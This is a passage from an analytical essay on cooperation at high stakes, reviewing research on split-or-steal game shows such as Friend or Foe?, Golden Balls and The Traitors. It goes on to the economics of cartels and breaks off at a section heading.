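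| Who chose, and against whom | Foe in season one | Foe in season two |
|---|---|---|
| Women against men | 48% | 66% |
| Women against women | 44% | 45% |
| White contestants against black ones | 46% | 75% |
| White contestants against white ones | 51% | 53% |
| Older contestants against younger ones | 38% | 62% |
| Older contestants against older ones | 40% | 55% |

Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues conclude that many contestants were conditional cooperators who had learned whom to distrust. Women's rate of defection against other women didn't change much, nor did white contestants' rate against other white contestants. Both rates should have risen if contestants had learned only that playing foe never pays less than playing friend.

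A simpler explanation for part of the overall rise is that the second season's contestants were younger, and younger contestants had defected more in the first. If both age groups had kept to their first-season rates, the change in ages alone would have raised the foe rate by about 4 percentage points, out of a total rise of 9.

The evidence for conditional cooperation is also less certain than it looks in the table. Women's foe rate rose by about 17 points more against men than against women, with a margin of error of about 23 points. In a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, chance would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time. Researchers usually want 5% or less. Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues report 8% for race and 21% for age, but the figure for race may be too high, since the rates and group sizes in their tables put it closer to 1%.

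Women in the second season fairly clearly treated male and female opponents differently. If they had treated both alike, a gap as wide as the one between 66% and 45% would appear less than 1% of the time. It is less clear that women in the first season treated them alike. On *Golden Balls*, van den Assem and colleagues found little sign that contestants cooperated more with people who were likely to cooperate.

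### Learning or stereotypes

If contestants were learning from the first season, they should have paid most attention to an opponent's age. Age was the only one of the three traits with a first-season gap too large to attribute to chance, and contestants stated their ages on air. Yet the evidence that they took age into account is weaker than the evidence for either of the other two traits.

In the first season, men played foe only about 6 percentage points more often than women. A woman who judged by those episodes would have put the chance of meeting a foe at 53% with a man and 46% with a woman. In the guilt model, this difference changes her choice only if her limit lies between those two figures. Probably too few women had limits in that narrow range to raise women's foe rate against men by 18 points. More likely, women expected men to defect much more often than men had in the first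 season. Watching people lose everything to a foe may have made contestants warier in general, and they may then have relied on existing stereotypes to decide whom to distrust.

Black contestants suffered most from this. Their higher foe rate in the first season came from only 40 people, and a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. They may also have expected their opponents, who were almost always white, to defect. In the second season, three-quarters of their white opponents defected. Black contestants' own foe rate rose to 71%, and their average winnings fell from 52% of the pot to 13%.

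Men's behaviour is harder to reconcile with the theory. Women now defected on men about two-thirds of the time, so a man who cooperated only with likely cooperators had good reason to choose foe against a woman. Yet men's foe rate against women rose only from 54% to 58%. Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues point out that people who always defect have no reason to change, but nearly half the men in the first season had chosen friend. Perhaps the men who still chose friend did not realise how women now saw them, or were willing to share whatever they expected their partner to do. The game is a weak prisoner's dilemma, so choosing friend cost them nothing when their partner chose foe.

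### How knowing more can leave people with less

The example from Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues in which players can recognise each other's type also shows that better information can reduce winnings. Half the players always choose foe, and the rest are conditional cooperators who accept an even chance of meeting a foe.

If players know only these proportions, two conditional cooperators meet in a quarter of games and share the pot. In half the games, one player takes everything from the other. In the remaining quarter, both choose foe and lose the money.

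If players can see each other's type, conditional cooperators share only with each other, so all the games that used to end with one winner now end with none:

| | Types unknown | Types known |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose friend | 25% of games | 25% of games |
| One friend, one foe | 50% | 0% |
| Both choose foe | 25% | 75% |
| Average winnings of a conditional cooperator | 25% of the pot | 25% of the pot |
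| Average winnings of someone who always chooses foe | 50% of the pot | Nothing |

Conditional cooperators win as much money as before and no longer feel the dismay of being exploited. Only the players who used to exploit them win less. More generally, if a share π of players always choose foe, the fraction of the pots that players take home falls from 1 − π² to (1 − π)². The difference, 2π(1 − π), is the share of games that pair a conditional cooperator with someone who always chooses foe.

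The first season's results were very close to those in the example with types unknown. Both players chose friend in 25% of games, both chose foe in 24%, and the choices differed in 51%. List calculates that contestants in that season forfeited nearly $100,000 by both choosing foe. In the second season, both chose foe in 36% of games, and the average contestant's winnings fell from 39% of the pot to 30%. If no pair had both chosen foe, the average would have been 50%.

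That is a much smaller change than in the example, as expected when contestants could judge a stranger only by sex, race and age. The two players' choices also matched only slightly more often than chance would predict. With a foe rate of 58%, both players would have chosen foe in 34% of games if they had chosen independently.

The losses did fall mainly on the groups that had cooperated less in the first season. Men's average winnings dropped from 43% of the pot to 26%, and younger contestants' from 45% to 30%. Women's winnings stayed at about 35%, while white contestants' fell by only 2 percentage points and older contestants' by only 5. Women who played against women won an average of 40% of the pot each in the second season, more than players in any other pairing by sex, race or age. Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues call this an "island of cooperation", although 45% of these women chose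 foe.

In the example, conditional cooperators know each player's type. On the show, they could judge the other player only by group, so they also defected on people who would have shared. When men played against women in the second season, 42% of the men chose friend. Contestants from groups with a bad reputation lost money whether or not they deserved that reputation, a cost that the example leaves out.

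Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues write that information reduces winnings whatever the share of players who always choose foe, but this holds only if conditional cooperators would choose friend without the information. Suppose that 60% of players always choose foe, and that conditional cooperators still tolerate no more than an even chance of meeting one. If nobody can tell the types apart, everyone chooses foe and wins nothing. If players can recognise each other's type, two conditional cooperators meet and share the pot in 16% of games. If guilt grows more slowly than the prize, conditional cooperators need more confidence in a partner before they will share a larger prize, so they are more likely to choose foe when they lack the information.

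## Golden Balls: split or steal for up to £100,150

The jackpot on *Golden Balls* depended mostly on a lottery, whereas the pot on *Friend or Foe?* depended on how well a pair had worked together. The *Golden Balls* jackpots were also larger, averaging £13,416, and the finalists talked to each other before they chose. Van den Assem and colleagues recorded the choices of 574 finalists in 287 episodes, all but one of the episodes ITV broadcast between June 2007 and December 2009.

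### How chance set the jackpot

Four contestants began each episode with sixteen golden balls. Twelve contained sums between £10 and £75,000, and four were "killer" balls. Each contestant got four balls, showed two to everyone and could lie about the other two. They then voted out one person, whose balls left the game too, and revealed what they had been hiding. The remaining three contestants repeated this with fifteen balls, which left two finalists. By then, each finalist might have lied to the other or tried to vote the other off the show.

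In the final draw, the finalists picked five balls at random from their ten balls and one more killer ball. Each cash ball added its sum to the jackpot, and each killer ball cut the jackpot to a tenth. If they drew £50,000, £1,000, two killer balls and £25,000 in that order, the jackpot would rise to £51,000, fall to £5,100 and then to £510, and end at £25,510.

Contestants tried to vote out people with killer balls, so the votes influenced which balls reached the final. But luck determined which five came out, so two pairs of contestants with identical balls could end up playing for very different sums. A jackpot of at least £5,000 was possible in every episode, yet the median jackpot was only £4,300.

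After the draw, the finalists talked for less than a minute, and then each chose a ball marked "split" or "steal" without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs were the same as on *Friend or Foe?*, with "split" replacing "friend" and "steal" replacing "foe". In the game for £100,150, a trainee accountant stole the whole jackpot from a collection agent who had chosen to split.

### How often finalists split

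Overall, 52.8% of finalists split. If the two choices in each game had been unrelated, both finalists would have split in 28% of games, because 0.528 × 0.528 is about 0.28. The other expected figures follow in the same way:

| Outcome | Games | Expected from chance pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Both split | 31% | 28% |
| One split and one stole | 44% | 50% |
| Both stole | 25% | 22% |

The two finalists' choices matched slightly more often than if finalists had been paired at random. The correlation was about 0.12, close to the limit of what chance alone could explain. Some of it must come from the jackpot, because both finalists faced the same sum and were more likely to choose "split" when it was small.

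This comparison is crude, but it covers everything a finalist might have picked up from her rival, including tone of voice and facial expression. Mixed outcomes, in which one finalist split and the other stole, were the most common result. They would have been rare if most finalists had been conditional cooperators who could tell what the other was about to do. When both finalists stole, neither got any money, which left about £1.1 million of the £3.9 million unclaimed across all episodes.

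### Splitting fell and then levelled off

Finalists who played for £500 or less split 73.4% of the time. The rate fell to about 45% as the jackpot rose, and van den Assem and colleagues detected no further decline above £1,500. In their models, fitted to the whole range of jackpots, splitting falls by 10 to 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the jackpot. Two other papers that use the show, *Golden balls* and *Determinants of Successful Cooperation in a Face-to-Face Social Dilemma*, also report less cooperation at higher stakes.

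Guilt of a fixed size does not explain this curve well. To split with a rival who is sure to split, a finalist would need guilt worth more than £250 for a jackpot of £500, and more than £25,000 for one of £50,000. Splitting would fall at the low end if about a quarter of the finalists valued their conscience or reputation at a few hundred pounds. But it hardly fell as the jackpot rose from £1,500 to tens of thousands, so almost nobody's guilt would have to be worth an amount in between. More likely, many people felt worse about stealing a larger sum. Others may have split because they expected their rival to steal, in which case splitting lost them no money.

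There is much less evidence about the largest jackpots than the range up to £100,150 suggests:

| Jackpot | Games | Finalists | Margin of error on the share who split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to £500 | 47 | 94 | ±10 points |
| £500 to £1,500 | 37 | 74 | ±11 points |
| £1,500 to £5,000 | 63 | 126 | ±9 points |
| £5,000 to £25,000 | 93 | 186 | ±7 points |
| £25,000 to £50,000 | 28 | 56 | ±13 points |
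| £50,000 to £100,150 | 19 | 38 | ±16 points |

If 45% of the 38 finalists in the top range split, the true rate for such jackpots could be anywhere from 29% to 61%. The data also don't establish that the split rate is flat above £1,500. Given the number of finalists in each range, the margin of error on the trend there is about 10 percentage points either way for a tenfold increase in the jackpot. The split rate could therefore have kept falling nearly as fast as its average over the whole range without the researchers detecting it.

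A collapse in cooperation at very high stakes is much harder to reconcile with the results. Both finalists stole in 25% of games, forfeiting 28% of the money, so the forfeited jackpots were only slightly larger than average. The 19 games with jackpots above £50,000 held at least about a quarter of all the money. If both finalists had stolen in all 19, they would have forfeited over 40% of the money.

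### Big peanuts

Van den Assem and colleagues attribute the high rate of splitting for small jackpots to the big peanuts effect. Someone who hoped for £40,000 may think £400 is not worth looking greedy for on national television, but she may accept the damage to her reputation for a sum that seems large to her.

To test this, they used the highest possible jackpot, which the host had announced before the last draw. Suppose two pairs each play for £2,000, but the first could have won £80,000 and the second £40,000. Both pairs should split equally often if only the money at stake matters, but the first pair should split more often if people judge the sum against what they could have won.

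Across all episodes, contestants split more often when the possible jackpot was higher, but chance could explain the difference. The effect was much clearer in the early episodes and shrank as more aired. Doubling the possible jackpot raised splitting by about 12 percentage points among contestants who recorded their show before any episode had aired, and by about 10 points in the first half of the run. It had no detectable effect in the second half.

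Later contestants probably relied less on the host's figure because they had watched the show and knew what people usually played for. The actual jackpot seems to have mattered about as much to them as to earlier contestants. They still treated small jackpots as small, but probably compared them with those they had seen on television.

Burton-Chellew and West (2012), in *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma*, found much the same in 143 episodes from the first three series. Half of their 286 finalists split. A tenfold increase in the jackpot reduced splitting by about 11 percentage points, and doubling the possible jackpot raised it by about 10. This agreement confirms that the first team coded and analysed the episodes soundly, but it is not independent evidence, because both teams watched the same footage and the second dataset covers nearly the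 same episodes as the half of the run where the first team found the effect.

From the second dataset, Burton-Chellew and West estimate that the possible jackpot mattered most when the actual jackpot was small, and stopped mattering once the actual jackpot reached about £30,000. The peanuts explanation predicts this, because £30,000 doesn't look small next to any sum the show offered.

The fading of the effect over time is less certain. Burton-Chellew and West report that the producers recorded each series in full before broadcasting it. The number of episodes a contestant could have watched therefore rose only a few times, between series, and anything else that changed between series might have caused the difference. The generosity over small jackpots has another possible explanation. A small jackpot usually meant that the finalists had just watched a killer ball wipe out most of their money,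 and sharing this bad luck may have made them kinder to each other. Their luck was worse when they could have won more. This would explain the effect of the possible jackpot in early episodes, but not why it disappeared later.

People seem to treat risk in a similar way. Van den Assem and colleagues describe a study of the game show *Deal or No Deal*, where prizes ran to €5 million. Unlucky contestants who still had thousands of euros to play for showed little or no caution. The same researchers ran two classroom versions, with average prizes of €40 and €400. Within each version, students became more cautious as the sums rose, but those playing for €400 were no more cautious overall than those playing for €40. The Japanese prisoner's dilemma experiments fit this pattern, since participants responded strongly to stakes they could compare.

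The amount in pounds is not enough to predict cooperation at very high stakes. Even a life-changing sum may seem minor to a person who was recently hoping for a hundred times as much, and she may then be more generous with it than its size suggests. Conversely, a sum should not seem small when it is the largest that anyone involved has ever thought possible.

### A rival's vote and a rival's promise

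Earlier rounds gave finalists reasons to like, resent or distrust each other. The 28 finalists whose opponent had tried to vote them off were about 21 percentage points less likely to split than other finalists, with a margin of error of about 18 points. The votes were officially anonymous, but contestants talked so openly about their intentions that van den Assem and colleagues could work out 95% of the votes.

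They interpret this as reciprocity, with people repaying an unkind act even though doing so could no longer help them. They also consider whether contestants had voted against people who seemed likely to steal. If so, finalists who had received more votes from anyone should have split less often, but there was no clear sign that they did. Finalists might also have wanted a reputation for retaliating, but none of them mentioned revenge when the host gave them a chance to explain their choice afterwards.

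Finalists were more forgiving of lies. Of the finalists, 41% had lied about their hidden balls in the first round and 36% in the second, but Van den Assem and colleagues found no sign that rivals treated them differently for it. Burton-Chellew and West found that finalists were less likely to split with rivals who had exaggerated the value of a cash ball, though not with those who had hidden a killer ball. However, only 30 finalists had exaggerated in the round they studied, and the larger dataset shows no significant effect of either kind of lie. Contestants probably thought of lying as part of the game, like bluffing in poker.

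In the final conversation, 53% of finalists explicitly promised to split or not to steal. Those who did were about 31 percentage points more likely to split, and a promise was the best single predictor of a finalist's choice. Finalists whose rival had promised were about 8 points less likely to split, with a margin of error of about 8 points. Conditional cooperators should have been more likely to split, since rivals who promised were more likely to do so. On a similar Dutch show, Belot and colleagues also found that a rival's promise did not make contestants more cooperative.

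The effect went the other way in the smaller dataset, where a rival's promise multiplied the odds of splitting by about 1.8, though this narrowly missed statistical significance. Burton-Chellew and West defined promises more strictly, counting "I will split" but not a promise to avoid stealing. Finalists may have found those plainer statements more convincing. Together, the two datasets are consistent with a modest positive effect of the clearest promises, but not with a strong effect of promises in general.

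Both teams adjusted their estimates for whether the finalist had made a promise herself, which could hide some conditional cooperation. If hearing a promise leads a finalist to make one too, and she then cooperates because she feels bound by it, her cooperation is attributed to her own promise rather than the one she heard. The outcomes in the table are unadjusted, so they don't have this problem, and they also show very little matching.

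Finalists could have used other clues to predict a rival's choice, such as age and sex. Among 20-year-olds, men were 22 percentage points less likely to split than women, but men became more cooperative with age, by over 1 point a year. Van den Assem and colleagues found little evidence that finalists considered these traits. In their estimates, finalists split less often against men and more often against rivals with a degree, who were somewhat more likely to split themselves. Conditional cooperation predicts both patterns, but only the education result was statistically significant, and with so many traits tested, one such result could easily be due to chance.

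Burton-Chellew and West report that over the first three series, women became more likely to split with women and less likely to split with men, much like women in the second season of *Friend or Foe?*. Van den Assem and colleagues found no sign that discrimination grew over the full run. The evidence that finalists ignored their rival's traits is therefore weaker than the evidence that they ignored promises.

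### Whether finalists could have known

The lack of conditional cooperation may mean that finalists wanted to match their rival's choice but couldn't predict it, or that they didn't want to match it. Van den Assem and colleagues favour the first explanation, and later research on the same footage partly supports it.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025), in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, showed 615 people clips of the final conversations and asked them to predict what one finalist would do. Each person watched 20 clips and could win money for an accurate prediction. They were right 53.5% of the time. About 54% of the contestants had split, so someone who guessed "split" every time would have done just as well. The viewers didn't improve when they learned the real outcome after each clip.

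Serra-Garcia and Gneezy then trained an algorithm on 302 of the contestants, using their age, sex, facial expressions, voice and words, along with the size of the prize. It correctly predicted 65.6% of the other 128 contestants' choices. Viewers therefore overlooked useful information in the conversations and the size of the prize.

Much of that information may simply have been whether a contestant made an explicit promise. If the 31-point gap between those who promised and those who did not applied to finalists in general, then about 67% of promisers split, compared with 36% of the others. Someone who believed every explicit promise and expected everyone else to steal would have been right about two-thirds of the time. This is as accurate as the algorithm, though the rule would probably do slightly worse on new contestants because it was derived from these ones. Prediction was therefore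 possible, but people did not seem to know which clues to trust.

Part of the difficulty is that more than 83% of conversations included some statement about intending to split, according to an analysis cited by Serra-Garcia and Gneezy. *Malleable Lies* (2019) shows that the exact wording made a difference. It classifies statements as explicit or implicit, and as conditional or unconditional. "I will split" is explicit and unconditional, "You can trust me" is implicit, and "I'll split if you do" is conditional.

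Finalists who used implicit or conditional statements were less likely to split. *Malleable Lies* proposes that people who plan to defect still dislike lying, so they choose words that they can later interpret as true. A finalist who said "you can trust me" and then stole can tell herself that she never promised to split. One who said she would split if her rival did can claim that she expected him to steal. AI developers' offers to slow down are similarly conditional, but developers could agree in advance on how to check each other's actions, which the finalists had no way to do.

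Gestures were even less reliable than words. In *Determinants of Successful Cooperation in a Face-to-Face Social Dilemma*, finalists who promised each other not to steal and shook hands on it were more likely to cooperate, but a handshake alone helped people steal successfully. Burton-Chellew and West similarly found that finalists split less often when either had touched the other. Finalists who started laughing were more likely to split, but their rivals did not noticeably respond to the laughter either.

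Finalists may also have made up their minds about each other before the last conversation. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy told some viewers when the algorithm was confident that a contestant would steal. Viewers put the chance of stealing at an average of 65% if they learned this before the clip and 53% if they learned it afterwards. Without the forecast, the average was 44%. People gave the forecast less weight once they had formed their own impression. The finalists had spent the whole show forming an impression of each other, so a promise in the last minute may have had little influence.

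### Whether finalists wanted to match each other

Van den Assem and colleagues prefer the explanation that finalists could not predict each other's choices, because of the result on votes. A finalist who steals from someone who voted against her evidently cares how that person has treated her, so it would be strange if she didn't care whether that person was about to share the jackpot or take all of it.

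The result on votes may also have arisen because finalists took a vote against them as a sign that their rival would steal, and so stole themselves. They would usually have been wrong, because people were not noticeably less likely to split with someone they had voted against, but they had no way of knowing that. In that case, their choice would be conditional cooperation based on a bad prediction rather than revenge. Both explanations suggest that finalists responded to each other, although only 28 people had received such a vote.

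Interviews from before the game suggest that many finalists did not respond much to the jackpot or to their rival. The producers privately asked contestants how they planned to play, and 148 of the 252 finalists with an interview in Burton-Chellew and West's data gave a clear answer. Of the 68 who planned to split, 69% split, compared with 29% of the 80 who planned to steal. That 40-point gap is larger than the gap between finalists who promised to split and those who did not. Overall, 70% of the 148 stuck to plans they had made before they knew the jackpot or who their rival would be. The other 104 finalists gave no clear answer, and some of them may have been waiting to see whom they would face.

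Promises may also have affected finalists in opposite ways. Stealing pays only if the rival splits, so a convincing promise makes stealing more tempting. With a jackpot of £4,300, stealing brings an extra £2,150 if the rival splits and nothing if he steals. If he has a 36% chance of splitting, stealing is worth an extra £770 or so on average. If a promise raises that chance to 67%, stealing is worth about £1,440. A finalist who would give up £1,000 to avoid looking greedy on television should therefore split with a rival who has promised nothing and steal from one who has promised to split. A conditional cooperator would do the opposite. If the show had both kinds of people, their responses could cancel out, and promises would appear to have no effect on average.

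Van den Assem and colleagues conclude that conditional cooperation is not very important when people have to rely on expectations. That fits *Golden Balls*, but it may not hold for an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Trusting a rival who stole cost a finalist no money. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma it does, so people have a much stronger reason to find out what the other side will do, and to defect if they can't.

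## Other television games and the limits of television evidence

As the jackpot grew, cooperation fell somewhat on *Golden Balls*, stayed level on *Friend or Foe?*, and seems to have risen on a Dutch show with the same final choice. Belot and colleagues analysed all 69 episodes of the Dutch show, *Deelt ie 't of deelt ie 't niet?* ("Will he share or not?"), which aired in spring 2002. The pots ranged from €380 to €26,600, with a median of €1,683, about six weeks' disposable income for a typical full-time worker.

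### The Dutch show

Five contestants each earned money by answering quiz questions. After each of the three rounds, that round's top earner eliminated another player, so the top earner in the third round chose an opponent for the final. The two finalists pooled their earnings, each made a short speech, and then each chose to share the pot or grab it.

Of the 138 finalists, 43% shared (55% of the women and 36% of the men). For every extra 10% of the pot a player had earned, the chance of sharing fell by 5 to 8 percentage points, depending on the model.

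Players were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to share for each extra €1,000 in the pot. Belot and colleagues describe this as significant only at the 10% level, although the evidence looks stronger in some of their models. The association is barely visible in the raw figures, where 41% of players shared when the pot was below the median and 44% shared when it was above. The margin of error on that difference is about 17 percentage points. The association seems to come mostly from the 13 games in which both players shared, where the median pot was €3,090. The median was €1,850 in the 23 games where both grabbed, slightly more than in the games where only one did.

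Belot and colleagues consider two theories, and neither predicts that players will share more often as the pot grows. Inequality aversion predicts no change. If looking greedy bothers players by a fixed amount, they should share larger pots less often, as they would with a fixed amount of guilt. When the other player has a 43% chance of sharing, a player will share the median pot only if not looking greedy is worth more than €362 to her, and the largest pot only if it is worth more than about €5,700.

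Chance is one likely explanation for the rise, and the quiz is another. In *Coöperatie in spelshows*, a review of research on cooperation in game shows, Van den Assem and van Dolder point out that people who are good at quizzes may differ from others in unrecorded ways, such as income. Richer contestants might both win larger pots and find it easier to share them. Belot and colleagues found no correlation between quiz performance and sharing, which counts against this explanation, but with 138 players they could easily have missed a modest correlation.

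Promises predicted choices here too, provided that players volunteered them. According to *Promises and cooperation* (2010), the published version of the study, players who volunteered a promise were 50 percentage points more likely to share. When the host asked players directly whether they would share, nearly all said yes, and their answers did not predict their choices. Van den Assem and van Dolder report one sign of conditional cooperation in the published results. The other finalist was somewhat more likely to share if the leader volunteered a promise, though the effect was only marginally significant. A promise from the other finalist had no detectable effect on the leader.

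### The three shows compared

| Show | Country | Decisions | Average prize | Range | Cooperated | Effect of a larger prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Friend or Foe?* | United States | 630 | $3,314 | $200 to $16,400 | 45% | None detected |
| *Deelt ie 't of deelt ie 't niet?* | Netherlands | 138 | €2,977 | €380 to €26,600 | 43% | Up 3 to 4 points per €1,000, on weak evidence |
| *Golden Balls* | United Kingdom | 574 | £13,416 | £3 to £100,150 | 53% | Down 10 to 12 points per tenfold increase, with no clear fall above £1,500 |

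At the exchange rates of the time, the average jackpot on *Golden Balls* was more than seven times the average pot on *Friend or Foe?*, yet finalists on *Golden Balls* cooperated more often. This is weak evidence that large prizes don't reduce cooperation, because the shows also differed in how much contestants talked and how they obtained the money.

Whether these rates are high depends on what they are compared with. Van den Assem and van Dolder consider them similar to those in laboratory experiments. Belot and colleagues cite prisoner's dilemma experiments in which only 20% to 30% cooperated, but also experiments in which people could talk or were not anonymous, where the rate was often well above 50%. Because the Dutch finalists cooperated less often than people in the second set of experiments, Belot and colleagues suspect that the large stakes encouraged grabbing. But they also found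 that players grabbed less when the pot was larger, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

### Newer shows

Newer shows with large prizes have so far produced only anecdotes. The best known is *The Traitors*, which began in the Netherlands in 2021. A few players, the Traitors, secretly try to eliminate the others, who try to vote them out. The Traitors Wiki, a fan site, lists four seasons that ended with a choice to share or steal the prize. Seven finalists in three of those seasons shared, and all three finalists in the other stole. The site is inconsistent about whether two of the seven, the Spanish finalists, had to choose.

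In the second Australian season of *The Traitors*, three Traitors reached the final and played for $200,000. All three stole and left with nothing, though Mediaweek reports that they had sworn to share. Knight (2026), in *Vote-Left*, counts 92 completed seasons in 30 countries, and this was the only one without a winner. But most seasons end with a vote rather than a choice to share or steal, so one in 92 is not an estimate of how often finalists betray each other.

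The Australian finalists also faced a harsher dilemma than players in pairs do. Under the rules that IFLScience describes, anyone who stole took the money from those who shared, and two who stole would divide it. If all three shared, each would get about $67,000, while a lone thief would get $200,000, which is three times as much. In a pair, a lone thief gets only twice as much as from sharing. If one of the other two stole, a player who also stole would get $100,000 and one who shared would get nothing. Sharing therefore lost a player money unless both of the others stole. The finalists had also reached the end by deceiving people for a whole season, so the size of the prize may have had little effect on their choices.

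### Splitting costs nothing against a thief

Some features of television may change cooperation by the same amount at every prize, while others may change it by different amounts at small and large prizes. The second kind matters more for estimating the effect of stakes, because a bias that raised cooperation equally at every prize would not change the difference between small and large prizes.

The most basic objection is that split-or-steal games are weak prisoner's dilemmas. With a jackpot of £10,000, a contestant whose partner splits gets £5,000 for splitting and £10,000 for stealing. If her partner steals, she gets nothing either way. The game would be a strict prisoner's dilemma if two thieves kept £2,000 each, because stealing would then pay her more whatever her partner did.

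| | Rival splits | Rival steals |
|---|---|---|
| **Split** | £5,000 | £0 |
| **Steal, as on television** | £10,000 | £0 |
| **Steal, in a strict dilemma** | £10,000 | £2,000 |

If a player thinks her rival has a 45% chance of splitting, stealing earns her an extra £2,250 on average in the television game and £3,350 in the strict dilemma. If she puts the chance at 10%, the gain falls to £500 on television but is still £2,300 in the strict dilemma. A player who expects her rival to steal therefore has little reason to steal on television, and cooperation is probably higher than it would be in a strict dilemma. How much higher is uncertain, because Mengel disagrees with Gächter and colleagues about whether lower risk encourages cooperation.

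Van den Assem and van Dolder answer that the game is still closer to a prisoner's dilemma than to chicken, a game in which a player does better by cooperating if the other defects. A contestant who has any doubt about her rival's choice can expect to earn more by stealing, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

This reply supports using the game as a test of selfishness, but the comparison between prizes may still be distorted. Suppose contestants expect 73% of rivals to split a jackpot of £500 but only 45% to split one of £50,000, roughly the actual rates on *Golden Balls*. The average gain from stealing then rises from about £180 to £11,250, or 62 times, although the jackpot is 100 times as large. If two contestants who both stole each kept a fifth of the jackpot, as in the last row of the table, the gain would rise 80 times. Growing distrust therefore weakens the temptation to steal more on television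 than it would in a strict dilemma, so television results may understate a decline in cooperation.

### The audience

Contestants know that many people will see what they do. Van den Assem and colleagues note that this could raise cooperation, because contestants may not want to look like jerks, or lower it, because they may not want to look like suckers. Most research on being observed finds that it makes people more generous, so the audience probably raises cooperation. The weak dilemma strengthens this effect, because someone who expects her rival to steal can look generous without giving up any money.

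The Dutch data offer some evidence that reputation mattered, because dislike of inequality does not easily explain the sharing. Suppose a player dislikes being behind at least as much as being ahead. Since sharing could leave her behind and grabbing could leave her ahead, she would share only if her opponent was at least as likely to share as to grab, even if she cared nothing for money. Wanting money would raise the likelihood she required. Dislike of inequality can therefore sustain sharing only if at least half of players share. Only 43% did, and both players had a predicted chance of sharing above one half in just 5 of the 69 games.

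Belot and colleagues conclude that concern for reputation probably explains part of the sharing. Their argument depends on players having had realistic expectations, since an optimist might share even if most people grab. Students who watched recordings of the show predicted a sharing rate of 42% on average, so extreme optimism seems unlikely, at least among spectators.

If contestants' concern for their reputation stayed fixed as the prize grew, it would matter less relative to the money, so cooperation would fall more steeply on television than in private. But viewers may think worse of someone who steals £50,000 than of someone who steals £500, which would make the decline less steep. Because every contestant faced an audience, television data can't separate these possibilities.

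One reply is that being anonymous is more unusual than being observed. Belot and colleagues point out that a manager who considers breaking an informal deal knows that business partners and colleagues will hear about it. Van den Assem and van Dolder add that students playing a game of risk in anonymous laboratories behaved much like contestants on *Deal or No Deal*. This supports using television evidence in general, but an audience is less likely to affect how people take risks alone than whether they steal from someone.

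### Who gets on the show

Contestants apply, and producers choose among them. Anyone could apply for *Golden Balls*, but the producers auditioned a shortlist and looked for "a good mix of characters". Competitive people may be keener to apply, which would lower cooperation, but producers may prefer people viewers will like, which could raise it.

Van den Assem and van Dolder reply that contestants resemble the general public more closely than the students in most experiments do, and that those students also choose to take part. On *Golden Balls*, students cooperated about as often as other contestants of the same age and education.

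Selection would distort the comparison between prizes mainly if different kinds of people played for different sums. That is unlikely on *Golden Balls*, where luck largely set the jackpot, and more likely on the quiz shows. But the *Golden Balls* results would still overstate the effect of the jackpot if people who apply to win money respond to it more strongly than others do.

The Dutch leaders also selected their opponents, but apparently not for trustworthiness. They chose the higher earner of the two remaining players 75% of the time. In 38 episodes, they had to choose between a man and a woman. The woman was the better choice in 37 of these, given her earnings and how likely she was to share, but leaders picked her in only 20 of those 37.

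Another suspicion is that producers rig the games. Van den Assem and van Dolder know of only one such accusation against a show used in behavioural research, the Italian version of *Deal or No Deal*. The accusation came from a programme competing for the same viewers and was never proved.

### Windfalls and earned pots

Contestants could not lose their own money. People may find it easier to share a prize they have just won than to give up savings, so windfalls probably raise cooperation. Most laboratory experiments also give participants the money they play with, so windfalls can't explain a difference between television and the laboratory.

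Playing for windfall money could still affect the comparison between prizes. Few people could give up £25,000 of their own money without hardship, but a contestant who shares a £50,000 jackpot gives up £25,000 that she never had. With a £500 jackpot, whether the money was already hers matters much less. If this difference affects contestants' choices, windfalls support cooperation most at the largest prizes, and television evidence understates how much cooperation would fall with higher stakes if people were giving up their own money.

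Contestants on the two quiz shows had at least earned the money. Feeling entitled to it made the main earner less willing to share, while winning it together may have made partners on *Friend or Foe?* more willing, so the effect on the overall cooperation rate is unclear. Earning the money is a bigger problem for comparing small and large pots, because pot size depended partly on skill at the quiz.

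*Golden Balls* avoids most of this problem, and it is the only one of the three shows where cooperation clearly fell as the prize grew. Differences between skilled and unskilled players may have hidden a similar fall on the quiz shows. But the fall on *Golden Balls* may be mostly a big peanuts effect, which is less likely on the quiz shows because contestants built up their pots question by question.

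### Face to face, and only once

In experiments, people usually cooperate more when they can see and talk to each other, so playing face to face probably raises cooperation on television. Players' speeches can also indicate whether they will share. In *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?*, Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven asked people to estimate, before and after the speeches, how likely each Dutch finalist was to share. The observers correctly expected more sharing from women and from players who volunteered a promise.

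Conversation between players would distort the comparison between prizes if people lied more readily for larger sums. Belot and colleagues found no clear relationship between the size of the pot and how likely a player was to promise to share and then grab.

Playing only once has the opposite effect on the overall rate, because nobody can punish a thief in a later round. Each contestant also faced only one prize and had no practice. Stakes had a larger effect on the people in Tokyo who played for several sums in one session, and on the Slovak proposers who had time to learn. Television games may therefore understate how much people used to small dilemmas would change their behaviour in a very large one.

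## Cartels and oil quotas: cooperation with billions at stake

No experimenter can pay people billions of dollars, but companies and governments have faced social dilemmas of that size. Rival producers form a cartel when they agree to keep a price up or hold output down, and each can then earn more by secretly breaking the agreement. Unlike contestants on *Golden Balls*, cartel members expect to deal with each other for years, so even selfish ones have later profits to protect. Their record is good evidence about whether repeated dealing sustains cooperation at very high stakes, but much weaker evidence about whether people cooperate out of conscience.

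### How a member defects

If four equal firms share $400 million a year, one that slightly undercuts the others can take all of it until they notice and start selling at cost, as in Rotemberg and Saloner's model. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, use a simpler version with steady demand to explain why cartels with more members are harder to sustain. With n equal firms, keeping the agreement pays only if the discount factor δ satisfies

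δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Four firms need a discount factor of at least 0.75 to sustain collusion, and ten need at least 0.9. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the size of the profit doesn't change these thresholds.

Real cartel members seldom cheat so openly. A firm may give a customer a secret discount, sell more than its quota, or take customers the cartel has assigned to another member. Its partners see their own sales fall, but they can't tell from that alone whether the cause is cheating or weak demand. High prices also attract producers outside the agreement, who can ruin a cartel even if every member keeps its promise.

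### How long cartels last and what ends them

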